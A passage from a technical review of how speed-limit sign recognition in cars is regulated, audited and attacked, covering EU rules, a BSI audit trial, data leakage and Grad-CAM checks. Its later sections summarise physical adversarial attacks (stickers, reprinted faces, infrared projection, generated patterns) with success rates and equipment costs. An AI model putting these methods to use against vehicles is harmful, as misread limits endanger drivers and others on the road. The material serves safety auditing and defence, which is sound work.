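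The protocol's 80% target may be harder to meet than the EU's 90%, because it counts the share of the total distance driven for which the system is correct, across all types of speed limit and without the EU's list of exclusions. The score at changes of limit covers only the types of limit that the manufacturer claims its system can recognise. A manufacturer can therefore keep its weakest type of limit out of that score, but not out of the score by distance.

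The score by distance depends even more on motorways than the EU test does. In each country, highways must make up at least 60% of the route, and urban roads only 5% to 10%. Suppose a car is right for 95% of the distance outside towns and never right in town. With 10% of the route in town, it scores 0.9 × 95% = 85.5% and gets both points, because the protocol sets no minimum score for each type of road. It would probably lose the points for changes of limit, since limits tend to change often in town.

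Euro NCAP is stricter than the EU rules about speed limits that depend on circumstances. If a sign sets a lower limit for rain, for example, the system must either show the limit that applies or indicate that there is a conditional limit it cannot work out. The EU rules allow a car to show only the limit for the most common conditions. Manufacturers can earn up to two further Euro NCAP points for systems that work out conditional limits, including limits that depend on time of day or vehicle type.

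Accuracy earns only 4 of the 40 points for vehicle assistance, while a cruise control that adopts the detected speed limit, with or without the driver's confirmation, earns 8. The scheme thus gives twice as many points for acting on the limit as for reading it correctly, even though acting on it makes errors more dangerous.

A longer route makes the result less dependent on luck, but it is still a single drive. Euro NCAP (2025) explains in its protocol for trucks that the test is an independent check on the manufacturer's own evidence and is not meant to provide statistically significant evidence of performance across Europe. The same caution should apply even more to a 400 km approval drive.

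### UN Regulation 155 protects the car, not the sign

None of the tests in the ISA rules uses a manipulated sign. The rules exclude signs damaged by vandalism from the requirements, and their only provision against tampering concerns the car. The manufacturer must explain to the technical service, in confidence, how it protects the system against "simple unauthorised modification", unless there is a second way to check that the system works. This provision is aimed at people who disable the warning, such as an owner who finds it annoying, rather than people who put stickers on road signs.

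UN Regulation 155, on cybersecurity, is the main regulation covering attacks on vehicles. EU law made it compulsory in two steps, on the same dates in 2022 and 2024 as ISA. A manufacturer needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, confirming that it has procedures to find, assess and control cyber risks throughout a vehicle's life, including new attacks that appear after the cars are on the road. For each vehicle type, the manufacturer must then assess the risks, put protective measures in place and test whether they work. The approval authority or its technical service examines the documents and checks measures by testing a vehicle.

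An annex to the regulation lists threats that every assessment must cover, including attacks on the manufacturer's servers, manipulated software updates, misuse of diagnostic ports and forged radio messages, such as false satellite positioning signals. Several of these threats matter for a sign display, because a forged message or a corrupted map could make it show the wrong speed limit. Altered road signs are not on the list. A person can alter a sign without breaking into the car, and the camera, network and display keep running the manufacturer's unmodified software.

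The manufacturer must also consider "any other relevant risk", so an authority could reasonably ask whether the risk assessment covers altered signs. The regulation does not specify how to test for them or how many misreadings would be acceptable. A manufacturer could argue that the risk is small because the car only informs the driver, so it needs no countermeasure and has nothing to test. Its cybersecurity approval would then depend on the same untested assumption about drivers as a QM rating under ISO 26262.

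### The AI Act after its 2026 amendment

The EU's AI Act of 2024 comes closer to addressing altered road signs. It requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by outsiders to change their output. Where appropriate, developers must take measures against adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err. An altered road sign would fit that description. The Act does not prescribe a particular test, but developers could hardly show that their measures work without testing some altered signs.

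However, carmakers do not have to meet these requirements directly. Most of the AI Act's provisions do not apply to the product laws listed in Section B of its Annex I, which include those on vehicle type approval. The Act amends these laws instead. Its full title, as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), lists the EU's general regulation on vehicle approval and Regulation 2019/2144, which makes ISA mandatory. The amendments require the Commission to take the requirements for high-risk systems into account when it adopts certain further rules on AI safety components. In Regulation 2019/2144, the added paragraph is in the article on automated vehicles, so it does not clearly extend to the ISA rules.

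The latest amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), leaves this arrangement for vehicles in place. It entered into force on 27 July 2026 and changes the AI Act and the EU regulations on aviation and machinery, but neither of the two vehicle regulations. The European Parliament's summary gives 2 August 2028 as the new date for applying the Act's high-risk requirements to AI systems that serve as safety components in products under EU safety legislation. *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*, an article by ERTICO, a European partnership for transport technology, names vehicle safety components as an example. This is misleading if it suggests that carmakers must meet those requirements from that date, because vehicles are still in Section B.

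The amendment also narrows the definition of a safety component. According to ERTICO, systems that serve only user convenience, performance optimisation or general assistance no longer count as high-risk. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component* also dates the new provisions to 2 August 2028. A manufacturer might describe a sign display without warnings as general assistance. That argument is weaker for ISA, because the EU made it mandatory to reduce accidents and its warnings depend on the same perceived speed limit. If the Commission later brings the AI Act's requirements into vehicle law, this definition could determine whether they cover the sign classifier.

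As of December 2026, neither UN Regulation 155 nor the AI Act expressly requires anyone to test a sign display with manipulated signs. The Commission could add such a test to the ISA rules, as well as a minimum score for recognising changes in the speed limit, but some new cars might not have to meet these requirements for years. ETSC's *EU plan to freeze safety rules for small electric cars* (2026) describes a Commission proposal to create a category of small electric cars and delay future safety upgrades for them until as late as 2036.

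## What an audit of the sign classifier can show

An auditor can test a sign classifier by giving it pictures of known signs and counting its mistakes, because nobody disputes the correct reading of a 50 sign. Collision avoidance is much harder to test, because it usually combines several sensors and has to decide whether, when and how hard to brake. The best decision depends on what a pedestrian or another driver does next, and experts may disagree about it even after the event.

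A sign assistant also needs only one camera and chooses from a fixed list of answers, and researchers have published tens of thousands of labelled sign pictures. These advantages made it a convenient first case for Alagarswamy and colleagues to try out their audit requirements. Their network failed both tests of its accuracy under difficult conditions but passed the reviews of its data and of the reasons for its decisions.

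### Fifty requirements and three steps

BSI's *AIMobilityAuditPrep* (2022) introduces 50 requirements for AI in vehicles, drawn up by a team from ZF, the BSI and TÜV Informationstechnik. They cover performance, robustness, explanations, external monitoring and documentation, but not fairness or privacy. Some apply to the whole vehicle system and others only to its AI component.

Most of the work was adapting existing safety and security standards, which assume that people write a program's rules. ISO 26262, for example, recommends comparing a system's design with the finished product. Nobody writes down how a neural network should tell a 30 sign from an 80 sign, so the team turned this recommendation into a requirement to explain the network's decisions.

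The team distinguishes metric-based tests, which produce a number, from evidence-based reviews, in which the auditor examines documents, code and data. Some requirements need both. In each case, the auditor sets and justifies any necessary parameters, describes the procedure, and gives a verdict of pass or fail. In a metric-based test, most of the judgement goes into choosing the parameters, such as a pass mark of 90%, because the verdict then only requires comparing the result with the pass mark.

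The team tried out three of the 50 requirements:

| Requirement | Type of test | Work needed to adapt it to a function | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7: Performance stays within the allowed worst-case error | Metric-based | Major | Fail in rain, fail under attack |
| 30: Training, test and evaluation data are independent | Evidence-based | Minor | Pass |
| 33: Explanations show how the model reaches its decisions | Both | Minor | Pass |

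For each ASIL, the catalogue states how strongly it recommends a requirement. It highly recommends these three at every level from A to D, so they would apply to the sign assistant whatever its ASIL. But the catalogue has no entry for QM, so the team could apply it only by assuming ASIL A. A manufacturer whose car only displays the sign could reject that assumption and argue that none of the 50 requirements applies.

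### 79% in simulated rain

The team trained its ResNet-18 network on the 43 classes of the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB) without augmentation, the common practice of randomly rotating, darkening or otherwise altering training pictures so that the network learns to cope with variation. For the rain test, software drew heavy rain over 2,580 pictures that the network had not seen in training. The network classified about 79% of them correctly and failed the test, which required 90%.

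The team chose the 90% pass mark themselves, reasoning that heavy rain is common in Germany and that an assistant with 90% accuracy would still be reliable enough. They offered the figure only as an example and said that domain experts would need to justify the one used in a real audit. It is unrelated to the 90% of distance in EU type approval.

An auditor could justify a pass mark by comparing the network with people. *Man vs. Computer*, by Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, tested 32 people on GTSRB pictures and found that the best networks in a 2011 competition classified them more accurately than they did. The auditor could run the same comparison on the rain pictures. A network that classified 90% of them correctly would be a poor substitute for looking at the sign if people managed 99%, but could be a real help if they managed only 80%.

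The simulated rain also needs checking. Alagarswamy and colleagues leave it to experts to judge whether the strength and structure of the drops are realistic. Besides putting streaks in a picture, real rain darkens the sky, leaves drops on the windscreen and makes wet surfaces reflect headlights. The simulation could be harsher or milder than ordinary heavy rain, so the 79% can't be taken as the accuracy to expect on a wet road.

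Conditions that are harmless separately can cause errors together. Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness testing of AI systems*, tested two networks on the same 43 classes. They counted a picture as robust only if the network classified it correctly after every alteration they tried within a given range. Robustness was 94.7% when they shifted the sign within the picture and 93.0% when they changed its size. If the two effects were independent, robustness to both changes together would be about 88% (0.947 × 0.930), but it was 85.5%.

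Testing a classifier under every combination of disturbances soon becomes impractical. Four kinds of disturbance at six levels each, counting "none" as a level, give 6⁴ = 1,296 combinations. *TestifAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) reduces the work by measuring only combinations of up to two disturbances and training a second model to predict the rest. One of its five test cases was a GTSRB classifier with 97.6% accuracy on unaltered pictures, tested under darkness, blur, overexposure and video transmission errors. Across the five cases, the method needed 60% to 80% fewer classifications and estimated overall robustness with an error of less than 7%. The predictions help find weak spots, but an auditor with a 90% pass mark would still have to run the real test when the prediction is close to 90%.

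The trial's 79% is also weak evidence about the networks in production cars. Training without augmentation made a weakness in rain likely, but a manufacturer would presumably include rainy pictures in its training data. Berghoff and colleagues expect manufacturers' networks to be more robust on average than their own. The paper on the trial doesn't give the network's accuracy on unaltered pictures, so readers cannot tell how much of the error the rain caused.

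### 21% under a digital attack

The team then repeated the test with an attack in place of the rain. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a standard way of finding changes to a picture that make a network misclassify it. Where training adjusts the weights to reduce the network's error, PGD adjusts the picture to increase it, in steps:

x_next = Π(x + α · sign(∇L))

Here x is the current picture and L is the network's error for the correct label. The gradient ∇L shows whether raising or lowering each colour value in the picture would increase the error. PGD moves each value by a small step α in the direction that increases the error. If a value then differs from the original by more than a fixed limit, Π brings it back within that limit. PGD then repeats these steps from the new picture.

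With a budget of 0.3, the network's accuracy fell to about 21%, so it failed this version of the test too. The budget usually means the largest permitted change to a colour value on a scale from 0 to 1. If it does here, a medium grey of 0.5 could become anything from 0.2 to 0.8. A person would easily notice changes of that size but might still be able to read the sign.

The network might have done badly even under a lower budget. One of the two networks that Berghoff and colleagues tested had 99.0% accuracy on unaltered pictures, but almost none of its correct answers stayed correct when every pixel could change by a limited amount. By comparison, 21% is surprisingly high for a network with no special defences. The attack may have used few steps or a different scale, but the paper doesn't specify the number of steps or the scale. A stronger attack might well have reduced the accuracy further,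 so 21% is best read as an upper limit on the network's accuracy under attacks within that budget.

A network that passed with a score of 95% would have withstood only one attack with particular settings, and another method might still defeat it. A failure is stronger evidence, because the auditor has the misclassified pictures as proof.

PGD as used here requires the network's weights and the ability to alter the picture after the camera has taken it. An attacker with that much access to the car's computer could probably change the displayed number directly. Alagarswamy and colleagues therefore call physical attacks, which alter the surroundings instead of the digital picture, the larger threat and the more important one to test.

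The same pass mark for rain and for attacks is also hard to justify. A driver may meet heavy rain every few weeks and never encounter an attack, so 90% could be too lenient for rain and unnecessarily strict for attacks. Setting separate pass marks would require estimating how often each occurs and how much harm the resulting errors do.

### Are the datasets independent?

All of these percentages depend on Requirement 30. If the training data included the test pictures, the network can do well by memorizing them. In data taken from video, this can happen even when the pictures are not identical, because frames recorded a fraction of a second apart show almost the same thing.

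Stallkamp and colleagues took this into account when they built GTSRB. They recorded about ten hours of video at 25 frames a second while driving in Germany in March, October and November 2010. From the frames showing each physical sign, they kept 30, spaced evenly over the approach, and put all 30 into the same set. The 12,630 test pictures therefore show only 421 physical signs, none of which appear in the training set. If they had assigned the pictures at random, almost every test picture would have had a very similar picture of the same sign in the training set.

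Alagarswamy and colleagues based their verdict on documents, code and the contents of the datasets. These showed that the pictures were in three disjoint sets before training began, which only means that no picture was in two sets. The team warns against spreading frames from one scene across different sets, but does not describe a check for this. Frames of one sign could have leaked from one set into another if the team divided the training pictures again at random, but not if it kept the division supplied with GTSRB.

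An experiment with data from Volvo Cars shows how much leakage can inflate a result. In *Improving Image Data Leakage Detection in Automotive Software*, Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2024) trained a detector on five driving sequences and tested it on two others. They then replaced some of the training pictures with an equal number of copies of test pictures, and repeated each step ten times with different random selections. They measured performance by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false alarms.

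| Share of test pictures copied into training | Mean average precision |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.486 |
| 10% | 0.595 |
| 50% | 0.760 |
| 100% | 0.835 |

Memorising the copied pictures alone cannot easily explain the first jump. If the detector scored perfectly on the copied 10% and no better than before on the rest, the average would rise only to about 0.54 (0.9 × 0.486 + 0.1 × 1). This is only roughly right, because the score is not a simple average over pictures. The larger jump suggests that the detector also improved on frames that resembled the copied ones, and near-identical frames would distort an audit in the same way.

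An auditor can search for such frames with a perceptual hash, a short code that is similar for pictures that look alike. Babu and colleagues used one to compare every training picture with every test picture, and found hardly any similar pairs in their original division. They also detected leakage in Kitti, a public dataset widely used in car research, using a separate method based on how scores rise as leakage increases.

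Documents alone may not reveal data leakage. *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception* (Babu, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with ten engineers at a car manufacturer. The engineers knew about leakage, but those who trained networks saw it as a matter of dividing data correctly, while designers and testers thought more about whether the data covered enough situations. They usually noticed leakage because a result looked suspicious, not through a tool, and relied largely on experience to prevent it. The study also notes that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 offer little guidance on the subject. An auditor should ask for the pictures and the code that divided them rather than accept a statement that the sets are independent.

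Even a properly divided dataset can be too narrow. Alagarswamy and colleagues note with approval that their sets follow the same distribution, which makes the comparison between them fair. But Stallkamp and colleagues recorded all the GTSRB video in daylight with one type of camera, so good results on it don't show how well a classifier works at night.

Some classes are also very small. Stallkamp and colleagues kept any class with at least nine physical signs and put about a quarter of the data into the test set, so the smallest classes have about two test signs, or 60 pictures. The rain test's 2,580 pictures average exactly 60 per class across the 43 classes, so the team probably used the same number for each. The result for a rare class may therefore depend on only two physical signs.

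A reliable division does not protect against deliberately corrupted training data. In BSI's example, an attacker adds wrongly labelled pictures of signs with a yellow sticky note to the training set. The trained network then misreads signs that carry such a note but otherwise works normally. Tests on ordinary pictures would be unlikely to reveal this. An evidence-based review has an advantage here because the auditor can ask where the pictures came from and who labelled them.

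### What a heat map proves

For Requirement 33, the team decided that the network should classify a sign by its figure, colours and/or shape. They checked this with Grad-CAM, a method that colours each area of a picture by how much it contributed to the result.

The network's last layers before the decision produce feature maps, coarse grids that indicate where certain patterns occur in the picture. For a chosen class, such as "speed limit 50", Grad-CAM calculates how strongly that class's score responds to each feature map. It multiplies each map by that influence, adds the results and discards negative values. It then enlarges the sum to the size of the picture to make a heat map, with red for the areas that did most to raise the score.

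The team produced heat maps for 60 random pictures in each class, 2,580 in all. The centre of the picture was the most important area throughout, so they recorded a pass. They set no numerical limit on how much of the heat could fall outside the sign.

The network was likely to pass from the start, because the pictures contain little background it could have relied on. According to the Institut für Neuroinformatik, which publishes the dataset, each picture has a border of 10% around the sign, or at least 5 pixels. If that means 10% on each side, the rectangle around the sign fills about 69% of the picture (1 ÷ 1.2²). The test would be more demanding on larger sections of the street scene, with the sign away from the centre.

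The criterion is also easy to meet because of the words "and/or". A network that relied only on the red ring would satisfy it, although the ring is the same on a 30 sign and an 80 sign. Grad-CAM shows where the relevant information is in the picture but not how the network uses it. Two networks could produce the same red patch over the number even if one of them confused a 3 with an 8.

In the trial, the network that passed the explanation check misread about four in five pictures under the PGD attack. Heat maps of ordinary pictures can expose some faults, such as recognising a sign by the trees behind it, but they are not evidence that the network will read an altered sign correctly.

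An auditor could measure the heat maps instead of judging them by eye. The dataset records a rectangle around the sign in each training picture, so software could calculate the share of the heat inside it and flag every picture where that share falls below a limit. Alagarswamy and colleagues suggest a similar automatic check on how much background information influences the decision. Comparing the heat maps of correct and incorrect answers would also help, because heat maps that look equally good in both cases cannot be used to tell right answers from wrong ones.

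### A classifier is only part of the system

The trial covered only the classifier, not the detector, the sign memory, the map or the display. The team calls for audits of more complete systems, real hardware and products already in use.

A complete system can be more accurate than its classifier. Suppose it compares five pictures of each sign and shows a limit if at least three agree. With 79% accuracy per picture and independent errors, at least three of the five would be correct for 93% of signs, and the network that failed in the rain would pass. But the errors are not independent, since the same rain and dirt affect all five pictures, so the improvement would be smaller and could disappear.

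The whole system can also do worse than the classifier. If the detector misses one sign in ten and the classifier reads 95% of the others correctly, the system gets only 85.5% of all signs right. A map might correct some of the remaining errors and introduce new ones. An audit of the classifier therefore cannot predict the number on the display without results for the other parts. Average accuracy over 43 classes is also a poor measure of accuracy on speed limits. With equal numbers of pictures per class, a network that misread every 30 speed-limit sign and nothing else would still score 97.7%.

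### From the trial to general standards

The BSI describes the 50 requirements as a first step towards a technical guideline. A follow-up project, AIMobilityAudit, was to turn them into concrete test criteria and recommendations for future vehicle safety tests. According to B2B Cyber Security, ZF was to carry it out for the BSI by September 2024, again with TÜV Informationstechnik. *Digital attack surfaces in the car*, a blog post by the consultancy Advisori, reports that the project produced a procedure for deriving and assessing test criteria but that substantial gaps in the standards remain.

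The BSI returned to the subject in its 2025 report on cybersecurity in road traffic. According to *BSI*, a heise online article about the report, the agency evaluated 107 reports of vulnerabilities and incidents from February 2024 to March 2025. In 18 of them, attackers could reach the weakness over the internet, while most required physical access or proximity. The agency also named manipulated inputs to AI components and sensors as a risk. Most of the cases it could classify came from security research, and criminals rarely exploited the flaws. This is a reason not to overstate the threat, but an attack using an altered road sign leaves no trace in the car's computer and might never be counted in such statistics.

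The BSI's next audit framework covers AI in general. usd's *A5* (2026) reports that the agency published a draft for providers and operators of AI systems in July 2026, with comments open until the end of August. For cars, a German research project with 24 partners and a budget of €34.5 million is developing a uniform way to prove the safety of AI in automated vehicles. The project is due to end in February 2028, according to Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe AI Engineering*.

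The international counterpart for cars is ISO/PAS 8800, a specification on safety and AI that was still in development during the trial and was published in December 2024. It extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI components, from setting safety requirements and collecting data to monitoring the finished product. The manufacturer has to argue, with evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. The specification sets no general pass mark such as 90%, so a manufacturer following it would have to derive the figure from the hazard, for instance from how often the display may show too high a limit near a school. However, as with ISO 21448, a manufacturer may decide that a display that only informs the driver is outside the specification's scope.

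The traffic sign profile by Carlton and Eshete is mostly about organisation. It is marked version 0.0 and applies the voluntary AI risk management framework from NIST, the US standards institute, to sign recognition. It recommends naming the person responsible for each legal obligation, keeping a risk register, and recording the plan, expected result and actual result of every test. It also advises manufacturers to publish information about how they developed and evaluated the system. In the accompanying survey, 56.6% of respondents said they would be more comfortable if they could see test data.

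An auditor could use the profile to find out who approved a pass mark of 90% and why, and the German trial's rain test to check whether the network reaches it. But the profile covers only automation from level 3 upwards, so it too leaves out cars that only display the sign.

### Auditing a car that is already on the road

The team in the trial had the network, the training data and the code, but an outside auditor examining a customer's car has far less. The European Commission sets out what periodic roadworthiness inspections must be able to check in cars with ISA, which gives an idea of what an outsider can access.

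| What the auditor wants to know | What the EU rules provide |
|---|---|
| Has the system detected a failure? | A warning light, visible when the driver switches the car on |
| Is the software unaltered? | A check through an electronic interface, if the car's technology allows it and the data are available |
| How old is the map? | A version that must be easy to verify |
| How did the supplier train the network? | No access for inspectors |
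| What did the display show on a particular journey? | No required log |

The warning light comes on for failures that the system can detect, such as a blocked camera, so it stays off when the classifier confidently reads a 30 as an 80. The software check can show that nobody has tampered with the program, but unaltered software may still misread signs. The check is useful mainly because an audit result applies to one version of the software, and after an update the auditor needs to know whether the car still has the classifier that passed.

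The map version helps an auditor find the cause of an error. If the display shows 50 beside a new 30 sign and the map predates the sign, the car may have relied on old map data. If the map already contains the 30 limit, the auditor should check the camera, the positioning or the rule that chooses between sources.

Reconstructing an error after a journey is much harder, because of the limits on keeping data about speeding incidents. Other approval rules may still require some data to be stored, and the Commission gives the example of the event data recorder, which stores data around a crash. If a driver does 50 in a 30 zone because the display shows 50, a record of the car's speed and the perceived limit at that moment could support the driver's account, but it would also document a speeding incident. A log of sign pictures and readings without the car's speed, which the regulation does not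 require, would raise fewer problems under this rule, although other privacy laws might still restrict it.

An auditor can still drive the car past real signs and film the display, which needs no cooperation from the manufacturer. If the car reads 29 randomly chosen signs without a mistake, the auditor can be 95% confident that its error rate on signs of that kind is below 10%, because a car with an error rate of 10% or more would read all 29 correctly less than 5% of the time (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1% takes 299 signs without a mistake. These figures apply only to the conditions of the test, so an auditor who wants to repeat the rain test on a real car has to wait for heavy rain or find a test track that can produce it.

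## How altered signs deceive the classifier

A classifier that reads almost every ordinary sign correctly can still misread one altered to deceive it. Researchers have caused such errors with stickers, reprinted sign faces and infrared light, mostly on networks they trained themselves. Cars on sale are harder to deceive. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* found no effect in 28 of the 30 combinations of car, sign and attack it tested. Attacks on research networks succeed much more often, and those results show how a classifier can fail, but they do not measure how often a driver would see a wrong speed limit.

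### Adversarial examples

Suppose a classifier f reads a picture x of a sign correctly, so f(x) = y, where y is the right label. An adversarial example is a picture x′ that differs little from x but receives a wrong label:

f(x′) ≠ y

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier assigns any wrong label. A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier assigns a particular wrong label y\* (f(x′) = y\*). BSI gives the example of a stop sign that an AI system recognises as a 100 km/h limit.

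The effect on a sign display depends on which wrong sign the classifier outputs. If the car misreads a 30 limit as a "no vehicles" sign, the display may keep showing the previous limit. If it misreads the 30 as a 50, the driver sees a new and believable number. Untargeted success rates count both errors equally.

"Differs little" can also mean several things. The PGD test in the German audit trial limited how far each colour value could change. A sticker completely changes a small area of the sign, so researchers limit its size instead. Neither limit guarantees that people will still read the sign correctly, which only a test with people can establish.

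### Why one picture is not enough

PGD alters the image after the camera captures it, but an attacker at the roadside can alter only what the camera sees. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) notes that changes that work digitally often fail in the physical world.

In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) explain why alterations that deceive a classifier in digital images may fail on real signs. As a car approaches a sign, the distance and angle change constantly, which changes the detail in each picture, and the light varies too. A camera may not register very small colour differences, and a printer cannot reproduce every colour exactly. Digital methods also tend to alter the background, which an attacker on the road does not control.

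The usual answer is to design the change for many conditions at once. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Outline of Deception*, use a simple version. Software makes N copies of the altered picture, each with a random rotation, size, brightness and contrast, and calculates the average score that the network gives the correct label:

average = (1/N) · [s(T₁(x′)) + … + s(T_N(x′))]

Here T₁ to T_N are the random variations and s is the score for the correct label. The software then adjusts the pattern to lower this average and repeats this with new variations.

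Suppose one pattern cuts the correct label's score to 0.05 from straight ahead but leaves it at 0.90 in three other views, for an average of 0.69. Another pattern cuts the score to 0.30 in all four views, so its average is 0.30. The second pattern is less effective from straight ahead, but the software selects it because it works throughout the approach.

Eykholt and colleagues combined simulated variations with real photographs of signs, because simulation can miss physical effects. They also penalised colours that print badly and confined the changes to the sign itself. These steps make the attack more robust, but according to Ji and colleagues, physical attacks typically need much larger changes than digital ones, which makes them easier for people to notice.

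### Stickers on a genuine sign

In the best-known sticker experiment, Eykholt and colleagues used a method they called Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2). They trained one network on 17 common American signs and another on German signs, replacing the German stop signs with American ones because they had no German stop sign to test. They put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, photographed it from 15 positions up to 12 metres away, and filmed it from a car travelling at up to 32 km/h.

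| Stickers | Network | Intended misreading | Success in photographs | Success in video frames from the car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graffiti-like words | American signs | 45 mph | 67% | Not tested |
| Abstract shapes | American signs | 45 mph | 100% | 84.8% |
| Abstract shapes | German signs | 80 km/h | 80% | 87.5% |

These attacks were targeted, so a frame counted as a success only if the network gave the intended speed limit. But the conditions favoured the attacker, because the researchers knew every weight in the networks and cropped each picture by hand. When they cropped the pictures less precisely, the abstract stickers produced the intended limit in only 70% of cases on the American network and 60% on the German one. The American network still misread the sign in 90% of cases, and the German one in 100%.

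A detector, which has to find the sign in the whole street scene, was harder to deceive at first. The title of a reply from the same year sums up its result: *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017). But Eykholt and colleagues soon reported that an improved version of RP2 could deceive a detector too.

The RP2 tests did not change one speed limit into another, which would threaten a speed limit display more directly. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) used the same method on a real 35 speed limit sign, with two printed bars covering about 19% of it. Four standard networks each classified photographs taken from four distances, and only 6 of the 16 classifications were correct. But the greatest distance was 4.6 metres, which a car at 50 km/h covers in a third of a second. A working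 system would normally have read the sign well before that, so the result gives little evidence about the part of the approach that matters most.

### Reprinted sign faces

An attacker can also cover the whole sign with a printed copy that contains slight changes all over. This gives the design software more area to work with than a few stickers would. When Eykholt and colleagues tried this with a stop sign, the network for American signs classified it as a 45 mph sign in every photograph and video frame. On a right-turn sign, they changed only the arrow. The network classified it as a stop sign in 11 of 15 photographs and misclassified the other four too.

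A reprinted face can also hide a sign. In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026), a test vehicle with a front camera approached a reprinted stop sign from 50 metres away. The detector missed the sign at 25 and 20 metres. A second model in the same vehicle, which outlines objects pixel by pixel, still found it at both distances because the printed pattern targeted only the detector.

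With spatial memorisation, a single correct detection can be enough to display a sign, so missing the sign at two distances may not affect the display. A hiding attack therefore has to work whenever the system might otherwise detect the sign.

### Light on the sign

An attacker can alter a sign by projecting light onto it, which leaves the sign undamaged and can be switched off. People can see a pattern from an ordinary projector, but not one in infrared light. Camera sensors respond to near-infrared light and typically record it as red, purple or magenta. Most cameras therefore have a filter that blocks it, but some manufacturers leave the filter out of car cameras to improve their view at night.

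In 2024, Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues reported in *Invisible Reflections* an attack that shines an infrared laser on part of a sign. They tested it with four cameras that lacked effective infrared filtering and with the two main designs for sign recognition, which detect and classify signs in either one step or two. The attack succeeded in up to 100% of cases indoors with everything stationary, and in at least 80.5% outdoors with the car moving at up to 13 km/h. It was untargeted, so the attacker could not choose what the system would read instead.

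In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025) removed that limitation by projecting a designed pattern instead of a laser spot, using equipment that cost less than $50. In the table, the stationary results are the share of ten patterns that worked outdoors, and the moving results are the share of video frames in which the attack succeeded.

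| Aim of the attack | Camera stationary | Car at 10 km/h | Car at 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a speed limit look lower, such as 100 as 30 | 90% | 99.4% | 98.0% |
| Make a speed limit look like the highest one | 80% | 93.7% | 90.0% |
| Make a stop sign look like a speed limit | 100% | 96.3% | 84.5% |
| Cause any misreading | 100% | 84.8% | 84.4% |
| Hide the sign from the detector | 100% | 79.8% | 85.7% |

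The second row is the most worrying for a display because it shows that an attacker can choose to raise the perceived limit. But the outdoor tests took place at an average of about 1,000 lux, which is fairly dim for daytime. *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports outdoor measurements of about 7,000 lux on a cloudy day and 18,000 on a sunny one. Brighter surroundings wash out the infrared pattern. When Zimmer and colleagues simulated attacks that make German speed limits look like a 20, success fell from 92% at 2,000 lux to 41% at 4,000. The method is therefore a greater threat in deep shade, at dusk and at night than on an open road at noon.

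The attacker also needs a pattern that works on a network they cannot inspect. In simulation, patterns that Zimmer and colleagues designed on one type of network deceived other types in 56% to 77% of cases, compared with over 95% on the original. They point out that an attacker could watch a car's dashboard to see how it reads an altered sign. This gives the attacker some feedback, but the display shows only the final result, not the scores that the researchers' method uses.

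*The Spectrum Strikes Back* (Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that shines infrared light from a rotating strip of LEDs in front of the sign, which the attacker can switch on for a particular car. In indoor tests on a German 30 sign, a 30 cm strip caused misreadings in 41% to 100% of frames at distances of 10 to 20 metres, depending on the network and the pattern. At 5 metres, the rate was no higher than 17%, so a car could still read the sign correctly just before passing it. A 20 cm strip caused misreadings in 20% to 100% of frames at that distance.

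With the 30 cm strip at 10 to 20 metres, the most common misreading was usually "no vehicles" and never another speed limit. A driver would therefore be more likely to see the previous limit than a false new one. The attack doesn't work in bright daylight, because the camera's exposure is then too short to capture the whole rotating pattern.

### Patterns from an image generator

Ma and colleagues used an image generator, a model that produces pictures from written descriptions, to create new patterns rather than alter genuine signs. A detector identifies these patterns as signs, but most people do not. The experiments also help explain why detectors and people classify the same sign differently.

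The description given to the image generator specifies a sign that keeps much of its usual appearance but has something else, such as a ghost or a robot, in place of its word or number. Software then adjusts the picture until a detector recognises it as the intended sign. In outdoor tests at up to 30 metres, the attack worked in 83.3% of video frames overall. Pictures meant to be recognised as a 5 km/h limit succeeded in at least 96% of frames in sun, under cloud and at night. For a stop sign, the success rate fell from 85% in sunshine to 48% at night.

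Ma and colleagues' patterns also worked on detectors they were not designed for. On six other detectors, the stop sign pattern succeeded in 64% to 100% of frames, and the method also deceived the sign recognition in two production cars. An older method that adjusts individual pixels reached a 98.6% success rate in simulation on the detector it was designed for, but no more than about 20% on any of seven others. One plausible reason is that pixel patterns exploit peculiarities of a single network, whereas different networks all learn a sign's general shape and colours, but Ma and colleagues say the reasons are still poorly understood.

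To find out which features matter, researchers removed one feature at a time from generated stop signs and showed the altered signs to 100 people and a detector.

| Feature removed | Still a stop sign to people | Still a stop sign to the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 35% | 62% |
| Colour | 28% | 69% |
| Text | 19% | 82% |
| Pattern | 37% | 71% |
| All four | 16% | 54% |

People depended most on the word to recognise a stop sign, while the detector depended more on shape and colour. This finding may not carry over fully to speed limits. A stop sign is the only octagonal sign on most roads, but 30 and 80 signs have the same shape and colours. To tell them apart, a network has to use the number, or a pattern it misclassifies as one.

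### A ring along the edge

Most earlier stickers covered part of the sign's number or symbol, where people look. Ji and colleagues looked for a place on a genuine sign where drivers would be less likely to notice a change. They used a thin ring along the sign's outline, which leaves the number uncovered. The ring is in colours similar to the surroundings and takes up less than 10% of the picture on average.

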